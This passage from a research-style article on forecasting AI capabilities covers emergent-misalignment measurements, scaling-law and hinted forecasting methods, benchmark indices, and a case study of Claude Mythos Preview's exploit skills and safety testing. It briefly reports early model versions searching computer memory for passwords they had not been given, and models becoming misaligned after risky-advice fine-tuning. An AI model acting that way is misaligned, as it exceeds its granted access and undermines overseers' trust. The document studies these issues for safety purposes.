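$$\cos\phi_t=\frac{(v_{t-5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert}$$

The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it goes back the way it came.

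They reproduced the misalignment and saw this measure peak at about step 200, but the peak did not correspond to the change in the model's answers. When they trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A turn in the parameters therefore did not reliably indicate a change in expressed values.

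This weakens the claim of a phase transition but doesn't refute it. Rao and colleagues measured the turn in a model with the smallest kind of adapter, but compared it with misalignment scores from a version with larger adapters. They also tested only one base model and used mainly one dataset.

Their other finding is a reason to be cautious about sudden changes in values more generally. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again, but this depended largely on the length of the training answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

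The scoring may make the change look more sudden. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 100, and Rao and colleagues, following Turner and colleagues, counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If a model's typical alignment score fell gradually from 40 to 20, the share of misaligned answers could rise sharply as scores dropped below 30. Plotting the average scores beside that share would help show whether the model had changed suddenly or its scores had gradually crossed the cutoff.

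## Forecasting a skill before it appears

Researchers found most of the changes described so far by looking back over finished runs. Forecasting is harder because the forecaster has to name the skill and commit to a score or a date while the model still fails at it. On the data-and-compute view, the forecaster can predict the model's loss and convert it into a test score; on the stage view, they can watch for whatever normally comes just before the skill.

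### From compute to loss to test score

Formulas for pretraining loss cover the first half of the calculation. For the second half, the forecaster takes small models and fits a curve that links their loss to their scores. A common choice is

$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b$$

Here $y$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly, $x$ is its loss on held-out text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. On a test with four options, $b$ is about 0.25, the score for guessing. Suppose that models with losses of 3.0 and 2.5 score 30% and 35%. The margin over guessing doubles from 5 to 10 points as the loss falls by 0.5. On this curve it doubles again with each further drop of 0.5, which gives scores of 45% at a loss of 2.0 and 65% at 1.5. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss would change the 45% by only about 1.4 points, so most of the risk is that the curve itself is wrong.

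OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the best-known early demonstration that test scores can be predicted. OpenAI accurately forecast the model's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted the success rate directly from compute, without using the loss. But it restricted the fit to problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. The result shows that a developer can predict how a weak skill will improve, which is easier than predicting when a missing one will appear.

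Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often curves from loss to score work. They returned to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: scores fell as the models got better at predicting text.
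- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction along the way.
- Noisy: scores improved, but with large fluctuations.
- Trendless: scores had no clear relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: scores followed an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

Only the breakthrough group resembles the emergent abilities of the 2022 debate, so the difficulty is wider than that debate suggests.

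Some of the irregular results may come from the experiments rather than the skills. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in one group's models and improved cleanly in the other's. The groups used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's scores seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% therefore describes one set of experiments, not a general success rate.

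The choice of held-out text also affects the forecast. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages instead, the models trained on C4 scored much higher at the same loss. This is probably because a model trained on little code predicts code badly, even if it does well on common-sense questions. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better. A curve fitted to one mixture of data can therefore mislead a developer who is about to train on another.

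Average performance across dozens of tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task, as Gadre and colleagues reported. That helps a developer who wants a generally better model, but not someone who needs to predict one skill.

### How wrong options spoil the forecast

On a multiple-choice test, predicting how likely a model will find the right answer is not enough. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps of the scoring. The team included all three authors of the mirage paper. Scoring a question works like this:

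1. Take the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Take the probability that it gives to each wrong option.
3. Divide the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options.
4. Count the answer as right if the correct option has the largest share.

The first quantity is closely related to the loss and tends to improve steadily. The last two also depend on the wrong options, which can improve at the same time. An invented question with four options shows what can happen:

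| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 10% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 1% | 15% |
| Probability of the other two together | 1% | 5% |
| Correct option's share of the total | 50% | 33% |
| Score | Right | Wrong |

The larger model assigns the correct answer five times as much probability as the smaller one does, which lowers the loss on that answer from 3.9 to 2.3. It still gets the question wrong because it has also learned to assign a plausible wrong option an even higher probability.

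Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relation further, and using the continuous Brier score did not restore it. This limits the advice many readers took from the mirage paper, which was to use continuous scores. A continuous score is no more predictable if it depends on something the forecaster has not modelled, such as the probability of the wrong options.

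Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem either. When a model shifts probability from one wrong option to another, the effect on its score depends on whether one of them was close to overtaking the correct option, so shifts in opposite directions may not cancel out.

One remedy would be to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some hope for this, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

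This explanation doesn't apply to tests with written answers, which have no fixed list of wrong options. Scores on those tests are usually hard to forecast because small models score close to zero, which is consistent with almost any score from larger models.

### Making a hard test easier for small models

One way to get information from near-zero scores is to let the model try each problem until it succeeds. The compute this takes grows very quickly as successes become rarer, since a model with a 0.01% success rate needs about 10,000 attempts for a single success.

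In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on the task. Scores then began to rise at a smaller model size, and the shift depended on how much task data the models received. They fitted a formula to this shift and extrapolated to models with almost no task data. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the compute would have the skill.

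Fine-tuning changes the model. A newer method, from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leaves the model alone and changes how much help it gets during the test. The amount of help is the hint level $H$, and $H=0$ is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At $H=0.3$, for example, the model sees the first 30%. The researchers reworded the solutions so that they did not contain the final answer.
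- Masking shows a solution with a random selection of its words hidden. At $H=0.3$, 70% of the words are hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token that the tested model writes.

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. For each token $j$, logit mixing adds the two models' scores:

$$s_j=z_{\text{model},j}+H\,z_{\text{teacher},j}$$

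Suppose the next token should be "12". The small model scores "12" at 1 and "15" at 2, while the teacher scores them at 4 and 1. On its own, the small model is more likely to produce "15". At $H=0.5$, adding half of the teacher's scores gives totals of 3 for "12" and 2.5 for "15", so "12" becomes more likely.

With more help, accuracy rose smoothly even for models that scored almost nothing on the original test. Larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at the same hint level. Raising the hint level therefore acted much like making the model larger, and van Adrichem and colleagues described both effects with one formula:

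$$\text{accuracy}=\max\bigl(F,\;L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula, $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute, so adding 1 to $C$ means ten times the compute. For families of released models, $C$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters instead. $F$ is a floor for the flat scores of weak models, and $L$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how strongly compute and hints improve the score, and $\beta_3$ shifts the whole curve.

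In an invented example, $F=0.02$, $L=0$ and $A=1$, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 inside the brackets of $\sigma$, and each unit of hint adds 3. One unit of hint then has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | $H=0$ | $H=1$ | $H=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 2% | 2% | 27% |
| $10^{20}$ | 2% | 8% | 62% |
| $10^{21}$ | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| $10^{22}$ | 8% | 62% | 97% |
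| $10^{23}$ | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A forecaster who has trained only the two smallest models sees 2% twice in the column without hints, which is no help. But the hinted scores in those two rows are enough to work out the rest. Converting each accuracy $p$ into $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ recovers the number inside $\sigma$:

- At $H=2$, the number rises from −1 to 0.5 between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5.
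- At $10^{20}$ FLOP, it rises from −2.5 to 0.5 between $H=1$ and $H=2$, so a unit of hint adds 3.
- For $10^{23}$ FLOP and no hint, start from 0.5, add three lots of 1.5 and subtract two lots of 3. The result is −1, or an accuracy of 27%.

The forecast is sensitive to the constants. If the forecaster put the effect of a hint at 3.3 instead of 3, the last step would give −1.6, and the forecast would drop to 17%.

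Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the formula to Delphi, a series of open models trained with $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. They forecast scores on GSM8K, on which Du and colleagues had found a threshold. The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems, while every model below $10^{22}$ FLOP solved 2% or fewer. Using logit mixing and only the models with up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, they forecast the score of the largest model, which was trained with a thousand times more compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score. A standard S-shaped curve, fitted to the same models without hints, was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points.

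The longest forecasts needed a teacher model for logit mixing and several seeds, as well as a set of small models. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt, and it had to split text into tokens in the same way as the Delphi models. Across nine forecasts, each from a different set of smaller models, the average error fell from 10.2 points with one seed for each amount of compute to 3.3 points with all the available seeds.

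Truncation and masking need only the worked solutions, but very weak models can't make much use of them. Delphi models below $10^{22}$ FLOP solved at most 12% of the problems under truncation, even when they saw the whole reworded solution. Masking and truncation missed in opposite directions when used alone for long forecasts, so van Adrichem and colleagues averaged them. This average beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons across Delphi and four families of released models. In one family, the standard curve predicted nearly 100% on competition maths for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast missed by 3 points.

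The results are impressive, but all the forecasts are retrospective. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after examining complete families of models, including the largest ones. Their main comparisons also left out cases in which no model ever scored above zero. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but the comparisons therefore don't show how often the method would predict a skill that never appears.

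### Predicting from past runs and expert solutions

Another option is to train a neural network to predict training curves, instead of looking for the right formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained such a network, NeuNeu, on the records of 144 training runs covering 6 model sizes and 24 datasets. NeuNeu takes a model's test scores from the first 20% of a run, plus the probabilities the model gives to a large sample of individual words, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

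On 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for curves that convert loss to a score. The curves had the advantage of using the true future loss, which Hu and colleagues gave them. NeuNeu also worked on 13 tasks it had not been trained on, and on a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. It also predicted a range meant to contain the middle 80% of outcomes, and 77.6% of the actual scores fell within that range.

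About 90% of the improvement came from the network and the early test scores, and only about 10% from the word-level probabilities. The early scores are less useful for forecasting a skill the model still lacks, because they may all be at the level of guessing. NeuNeu could miss such a skill and still have a low average error, since missing a 50-point jump on one of the 66 tasks would add less than 0.8 points to the average. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu only on classification tasks, in which a model picks from given answers, so the results don't show that it could have forecast the jump on GSM8K.

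In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor of later performance than early scores. They had a model read a solution from an expert, such as a person or a strong AI model, and measured how well it predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the next step when given the previous ones. One measure is the share of the expert's tokens that are among the model's five most likely choices. Combining 10 such measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens gave 80 proxy metrics.

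A test of the forecasts used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B's training to predict its scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. The proxy for each benchmark was chosen by how well it extrapolated within those early checkpoints. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

The proxy's advantage was uneven, and it had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the proxy missed by 0.3 points and the loss curve by 9.4. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the proxy missed by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. All ten forecasts came from one training run, so we can't tell from them how well the method works on other models.

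On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues forecast the proxy itself with an error of about 3% of its range. This isn't enough to forecast success, because a model might keep getting better at predicting the expert's tokens without solving a single problem. The forecaster would also need to know which value of the proxy goes with the first correct answers. For now, these metrics are more useful for ranking models on hard tests than for predicting when a new skill will appear.

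### Watching for a precursor during training

If models develop in stages, researchers may be able to forecast a skill by looking inside the model during training. Induction heads are the natural test case because researchers know that a previous-token head has to form first.

Howe used this order to build an alarm that went off when an early head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed threshold. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. He counted the skill as present once a model predicted repeated text much better than new text at two successive tests.

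The models acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order of their alarms closely matched the order in which they learned to copy almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before the skill, about 15% of the training up to that point. The equation of Aoyama and colleagues would predict the same step for all 30 runs, because it depends only on their settings. With the alarm, Howe could narrow the prediction for each run to a 300-step range, and the skill appeared within that range in all 15 runs he had set aside for testing.

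The loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps. By the time the loss had dropped enough to trigger the best loss-based rule, the model was already learning to copy. A less strict threshold might have given an earlier but less accurate warning, so the comparison doesn't establish the limits of forecasting from loss. Still, the internal measurement gave useful warning time that this loss rule did not. This is one of the few results in which knowing a model's place in a sequence improves a forecast.

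An alarm also has to stay silent when the skill is not going to appear. Howe tested this with 15 runs in which copying could not develop, ten because the text contained no repetition and five because the model had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm.

He then redesigned the language so that the previous token helped predict the next one even without repetition. This made the precursor useful on its own, and the alarm went off in all ten runs in which he had blocked copying. The precursor was still necessary for the skill, but it no longer indicated that the skill would appear.

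The fix was to require a second signal, an early improvement in the model's predictions of repeated text. When both signals had to appear at the same checkpoint, none of the ten blocked runs caused a false alarm, and the median warning time in successful runs was 1,900 steps. With only ten blocked runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

The length of the warning also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the precursor and the skill 2.27 times as long, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the skill, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore switched to forecasting that the skill would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 10,000 would give a forecast of steps 11,100 to 13,600. He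 fixed this range before testing it on five new runs with a different learning rate, and the skill appeared within the range in all five.

This is a single-author preprint about one skill with a known mechanism, and the models in the main experiments were tiny. Howe recorded his predictions before each test, but in his own public code repository rather than with an independent registry. Larger models give only rough support. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens, but copying was not. Copying had appeared by the next checkpoint he examined, at 21 billion. This order fits the prediction, but the checkpoints are too far apart to measure how long before copying the precursor appeared.

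For most skills, nobody knows a precursor. An induction head performs a simple function, and researchers had worked out its parts before Howe built the alarm. Writing a working program probably requires many mechanisms, and models trained from different random seeds may combine them differently. Baherwani and colleagues found that even for copying, a single model used partly different attention heads for different prompts.

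### What each method has to know in advance

The methods need different information, and they fail for different reasons:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then test score | Smaller models trained in a similar way, some of them already above guessing | The scores stay flat, change direction or depend on wrong options |
| Fine-tuning small models | Training data for the task and many extra training runs | The target is too far beyond the small models |
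| Hinted scaling laws | Worked solutions, models of several sizes and, for the longest forecasts, several seeds and a suitable teacher | Weak models can't use the hints, or the exchange rate between hints and compute changes |
| Learned predictor | Records of many past runs and the first part of the current one | The early scores contain no sign of the skill |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions and early checkpoints | The chosen metric stops tracking success |
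| Precursor alarm | The skill's mechanism and frequent internal measurements | The precursor forms for another reason |

Only the first three can help a developer decide whether to start a large run. The others need measurements from the run itself, but they can still help the developer decide whether to stop it or test more carefully.

A change in training methods can make any of these forecasts wrong. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores developers could expect after post-training from a given amount of pretraining compute. The estimates held up well for later models on four of six benchmarks, but on hard maths problems the attainable score kept rising at the same compute, so a forecast from older models would have been too low even with the right figure for compute. Howe's fixed warning of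 975 steps also failed when only the learning rate or the batch size changed.

The methods also differ in how well researchers have checked them for false alarms. Howe built training runs in which the skill could not appear and found that his first alarm was unreliable. The main tests of hinted scaling laws used skills that did appear in at least one model. To check these laws in a similar way, a developer could train a series of small models on data that lacks something the skill requires and see whether the formula still predicts success.

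All six methods require a skill that someone has already named and can test. Hints and proxy metrics also need good solutions, which are hardest to get for problems that no person or model can yet solve. A precursor alarm doesn't need a solution to every problem, but it needs an explanation of how a model performs the skill, which researchers usually get by studying a model that already has it.

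## Forecasting the next frontier models from earlier ones

Most of these methods need a developer's own checkpoints, or a family of small models trained the same way as the large one. Outsiders rarely have either, and developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) seldom reveal how much compute they used. Outsiders have test scores and release dates, so they usually plot the scores against the dates and extend the line.

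### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

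$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

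The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, in a nearly straight line. But the same steady rise looks very different from one benchmark to another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
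| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time this takes at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

The same models might appear to make a sudden leap if judged only by ARC-AGI, but to improve slowly over the same period if judged only by WeirdML.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. In September, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. Extending the trend from GPT-5 would have given about 165 for that month, so the trend has predicted the aggregate score well.

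The method doesn't assume that the trend is straight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that capability rises linearly over time even though the model contains no information about time or compute. But the formula determines the spacing of the scale, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 120 to 130.

### Time horizons

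METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours or replace someone for that long.

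METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut recent estimates by up to 20%. In May, it estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

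That lower bound is of little use to a forecaster. Extended from GPT-5, the 89-day trend predicts a horizon of about 24 hours for April 2026, and the 196-day trend predicts about 8 hours. A horizon of at least 16 hours fits the slower trend badly, but the model could be on the faster trend, a little below it or far above it.

### What a straight line over time can mean

Each point on a graph of the frontier over time is a different model, as on a graph of model sizes, but here the models often come from different companies. The line includes only models that set a new record, so it can never go down.

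The slope also mixes several causes. Suppose that the index rises by 13 points whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) becomes ten times larger. Developers use four times as much compute every year, and better methods and data are worth another factor of three. The index then rises by

$$13\times(\log_{10}4+\log_{10}3)\approx14\text{ points a year}$$

If a chip shortage limited compute growth to a factor of two, the rise would fall to about 10 points a year, even though networks learned in the same way as before. These figures are invented, but any steady slope may only reflect steady growth in investment and research.

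Forecasts also depend on what developers choose to train. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster from April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. Among non-reasoning models, the best ECI scores rose by only 6 points a year. Extending that trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, would have given a forecast of 142 two years later, about 20 points below the actual best score.

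Calling reasoning models a new stage would not improve the forecast. Developers chose to make this change, and people inside the companies knew about it before it appeared on any graph.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this ability to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills" ("agentic" means carried out over many steps with tools). On this account, a general improvement also produced the dangerous skill. This is plausible, because an exploit is a program, and writing one requires a close understanding of someone else's code. But the explanation is the developer's own, and a proper test would compare two training runs that differ only in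 how much security material they contain.

The size of the jump depends on the test:

| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crashing a program through a flaw that the model has a description of | 67%, later revised to 74% | 83% |
| ExploitGym | Running unauthorised code through a known flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Taking full control of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

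The first row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), except for the revision, which Epoch AI reports. The other two rows come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). ExploitGym scores each attempt as all or nothing, which can exaggerate a jump. But ExploitBench also records 16 intermediate steps, and Mythos Preview was well ahead on those too.

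Neither of the harder tests was available when the model came out. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that no public exploit benchmark was then difficult enough to measure the model's ability. An outsider in March could have forecast its scores on the existing tests fairly well, but would have learned little about how well it could develop exploits.

Anthropic also tested whether its models in general had started to improve faster. It built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable to the public ones. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models was the breakpoint.

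The range is wide because the second line is fitted to so few models. Suppose the early trend is 14 points a year, and the newest model comes out two months after its predecessor and scores 7 points higher. A line between those two rises by 42 points a year, which gives a ratio of 3. If the breakpoint moves back to a model released three months before the predecessor and scoring 3.5 points lower than it, the line to the same newest model rises by about 25 points a year and the ratio drops to 1.8.

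Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place the new model precisely, and it warns that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the jump look larger or smaller. It also says it doesn't know whether later models will follow the steeper trend. So far, the public index for all developers has stayed close to its old trend.

This ratio was meant to show whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for that at two years of progress in one, and most of the range of ratios is above 2. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, mainly because extensive daily use suggested that the model was not close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic also traced the gains behind the bend in the slope to human research by interviewing the people involved, but says this is the evidence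 it is least able to substantiate publicly. Faster progress looks the same on the graph whatever caused it, so the slope can't show whether AI was responsible.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied the same kind of index to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The jump was real, so, but its size is uncertain. The analysis is independent but uses some data that is not. For example, Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, and the benchmark's creators then verified the results.

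These benchmarks mostly measure how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at discovering them. At 21 organisations with access to the model, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The accuracy of a forecast about "cyber skills" would therefore have depended on whether it meant exploiting flaws or discovering them.

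### What each view would have predicted

On the data-and-compute view, a model that is much better at coding should also be better at exploiting software. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, which is consistent with this view. But outsiders could not have used the view to predict the size of the improvement, because they didn't know the compute, the data or the research advance behind the model. Even Anthropic would have needed a curve linking coding ability to successful exploits, which would have been hard to fit because Opus 4.6 was still close to zero on the hardest tests.

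Someone who believed in stages would have looked for an order in which abilities appear. ExploitBench offers a candidate: its steps run from triggering a flaw, through partial control of memory, to escaping V8's sandbox and running arbitrary code. All the models that Cheng and colleagues report on could trigger the flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. In February, a forecaster who knew this order could have correctly predicted the next step.

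This is weak evidence for the stage view because Brainerd's objection to Piaget applies here too. The task itself largely determines the order, since a model can hardly escape the sandbox before it has gained some control inside it. The ladder also doesn't predict timing. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, and nothing about the lower steps indicated that the upper ones would follow so soon.

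The general index could not have identified the change either. It gives each model one number, and a surprising result on one benchmark counts mostly as noise. If all 41 benchmarks had equal weight and a model gained 20 points' worth of ability on only one of them, its ECI would rise by about half a point, while the uncertainty intervals for recent frontier models extend about 3 points either way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups the index's benchmarks under coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, with no separate group for cybersecurity. Anthropic's version of the index did bend upwards, but only because Mythos Preview was better at many things. Detecting the change in cybersecurity skill required a dedicated index, which Epoch AI published two months after the announcement.

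### How past forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores would rise. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores a year ahead, and he reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected about 13% on the MATH competition problems, where the best model reached about 50%, and 57% on the MMLU exam questions, where the best result was about 67%. However, progress was slightly slower than they had forecast on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate manipulation.

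The pattern seems to have continued. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a good forecasting record, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveys is substantially underestimating progress.

Developers have made similar mistakes about their own models. Anthropic measures how much simulated money its models can steal by exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds on a blockchain. The total had doubled every 1.1 months, and Anthropic's researchers expected the growth to level off eventually. Cheng and colleagues report that it has instead sped up so far, with the total now doubling every 0.7 months. The updated test has only 12 contracts, so one or two large ones can change the total greatly.

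### Testing intervals and safety margins

If nobody can predict when a dangerous skill will appear, developers have to test for it often enough to notice it in time. Early safety frameworks tied the testing schedule to compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It aimed for enough margin that a model that passed would probably still be safe with six times the effective compute. OpenAI's draft framework of the same year called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

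These rules make sense if skills improve smoothly with compute. In the invented example above, a fourfold increase in compute raises the index by about 8 points, equal to nearly seven months of the trend. But the rules are far too coarse within a single training run. Howe expected copying to appear before a run reached 1.5 times the alarm step, while under a fourfold rule the next test would come at four times that step. Reinforcement learning is also a problem, because success on the Manufactoria puzzles rose from almost zero to nearly 100% in a run that used very little compute compared with pretraining.

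The third and current version of Anthropic's policy relies on comparisons between models instead. According to the system card, Anthropic must regularly publish Risk Reports. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. The decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not come from these requirements. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They note that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

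Mythos Preview shows why it helps to test a model several times during development. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version released in April was much stronger. Anthropic first gave its staff an early version on 24 February, only six weeks before the announcement. Results from testing the early checkpoint would have been badly out of date by the release.

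More frequent tests only help if they cover the right situations. Anthropic ran automated audits of the model's behaviour throughout training and, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before using the model widely inside the company. After this review, early versions still took reckless actions, such as searching a computer's memory for passwords they had not been given. Anthropic admits it had not realised how risky these versions were, partly because the audits could not imitate long working sessions on networked computers.

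The safety margin has to cover both measurement error and growth before the next test. For example, with an error of 3 points on the ECI scale and a test every three months, a model improving at 14 points a year could gain 3.5 points between tests, so precautions should begin 6.5 points below the danger level. If progress sped up by the ratios Anthropic found, the gain between tests would be 6.5 to 15 points. The margin would then have to be about 10 to 18 points, and the upper figure is more than a year of progress at the original rate.

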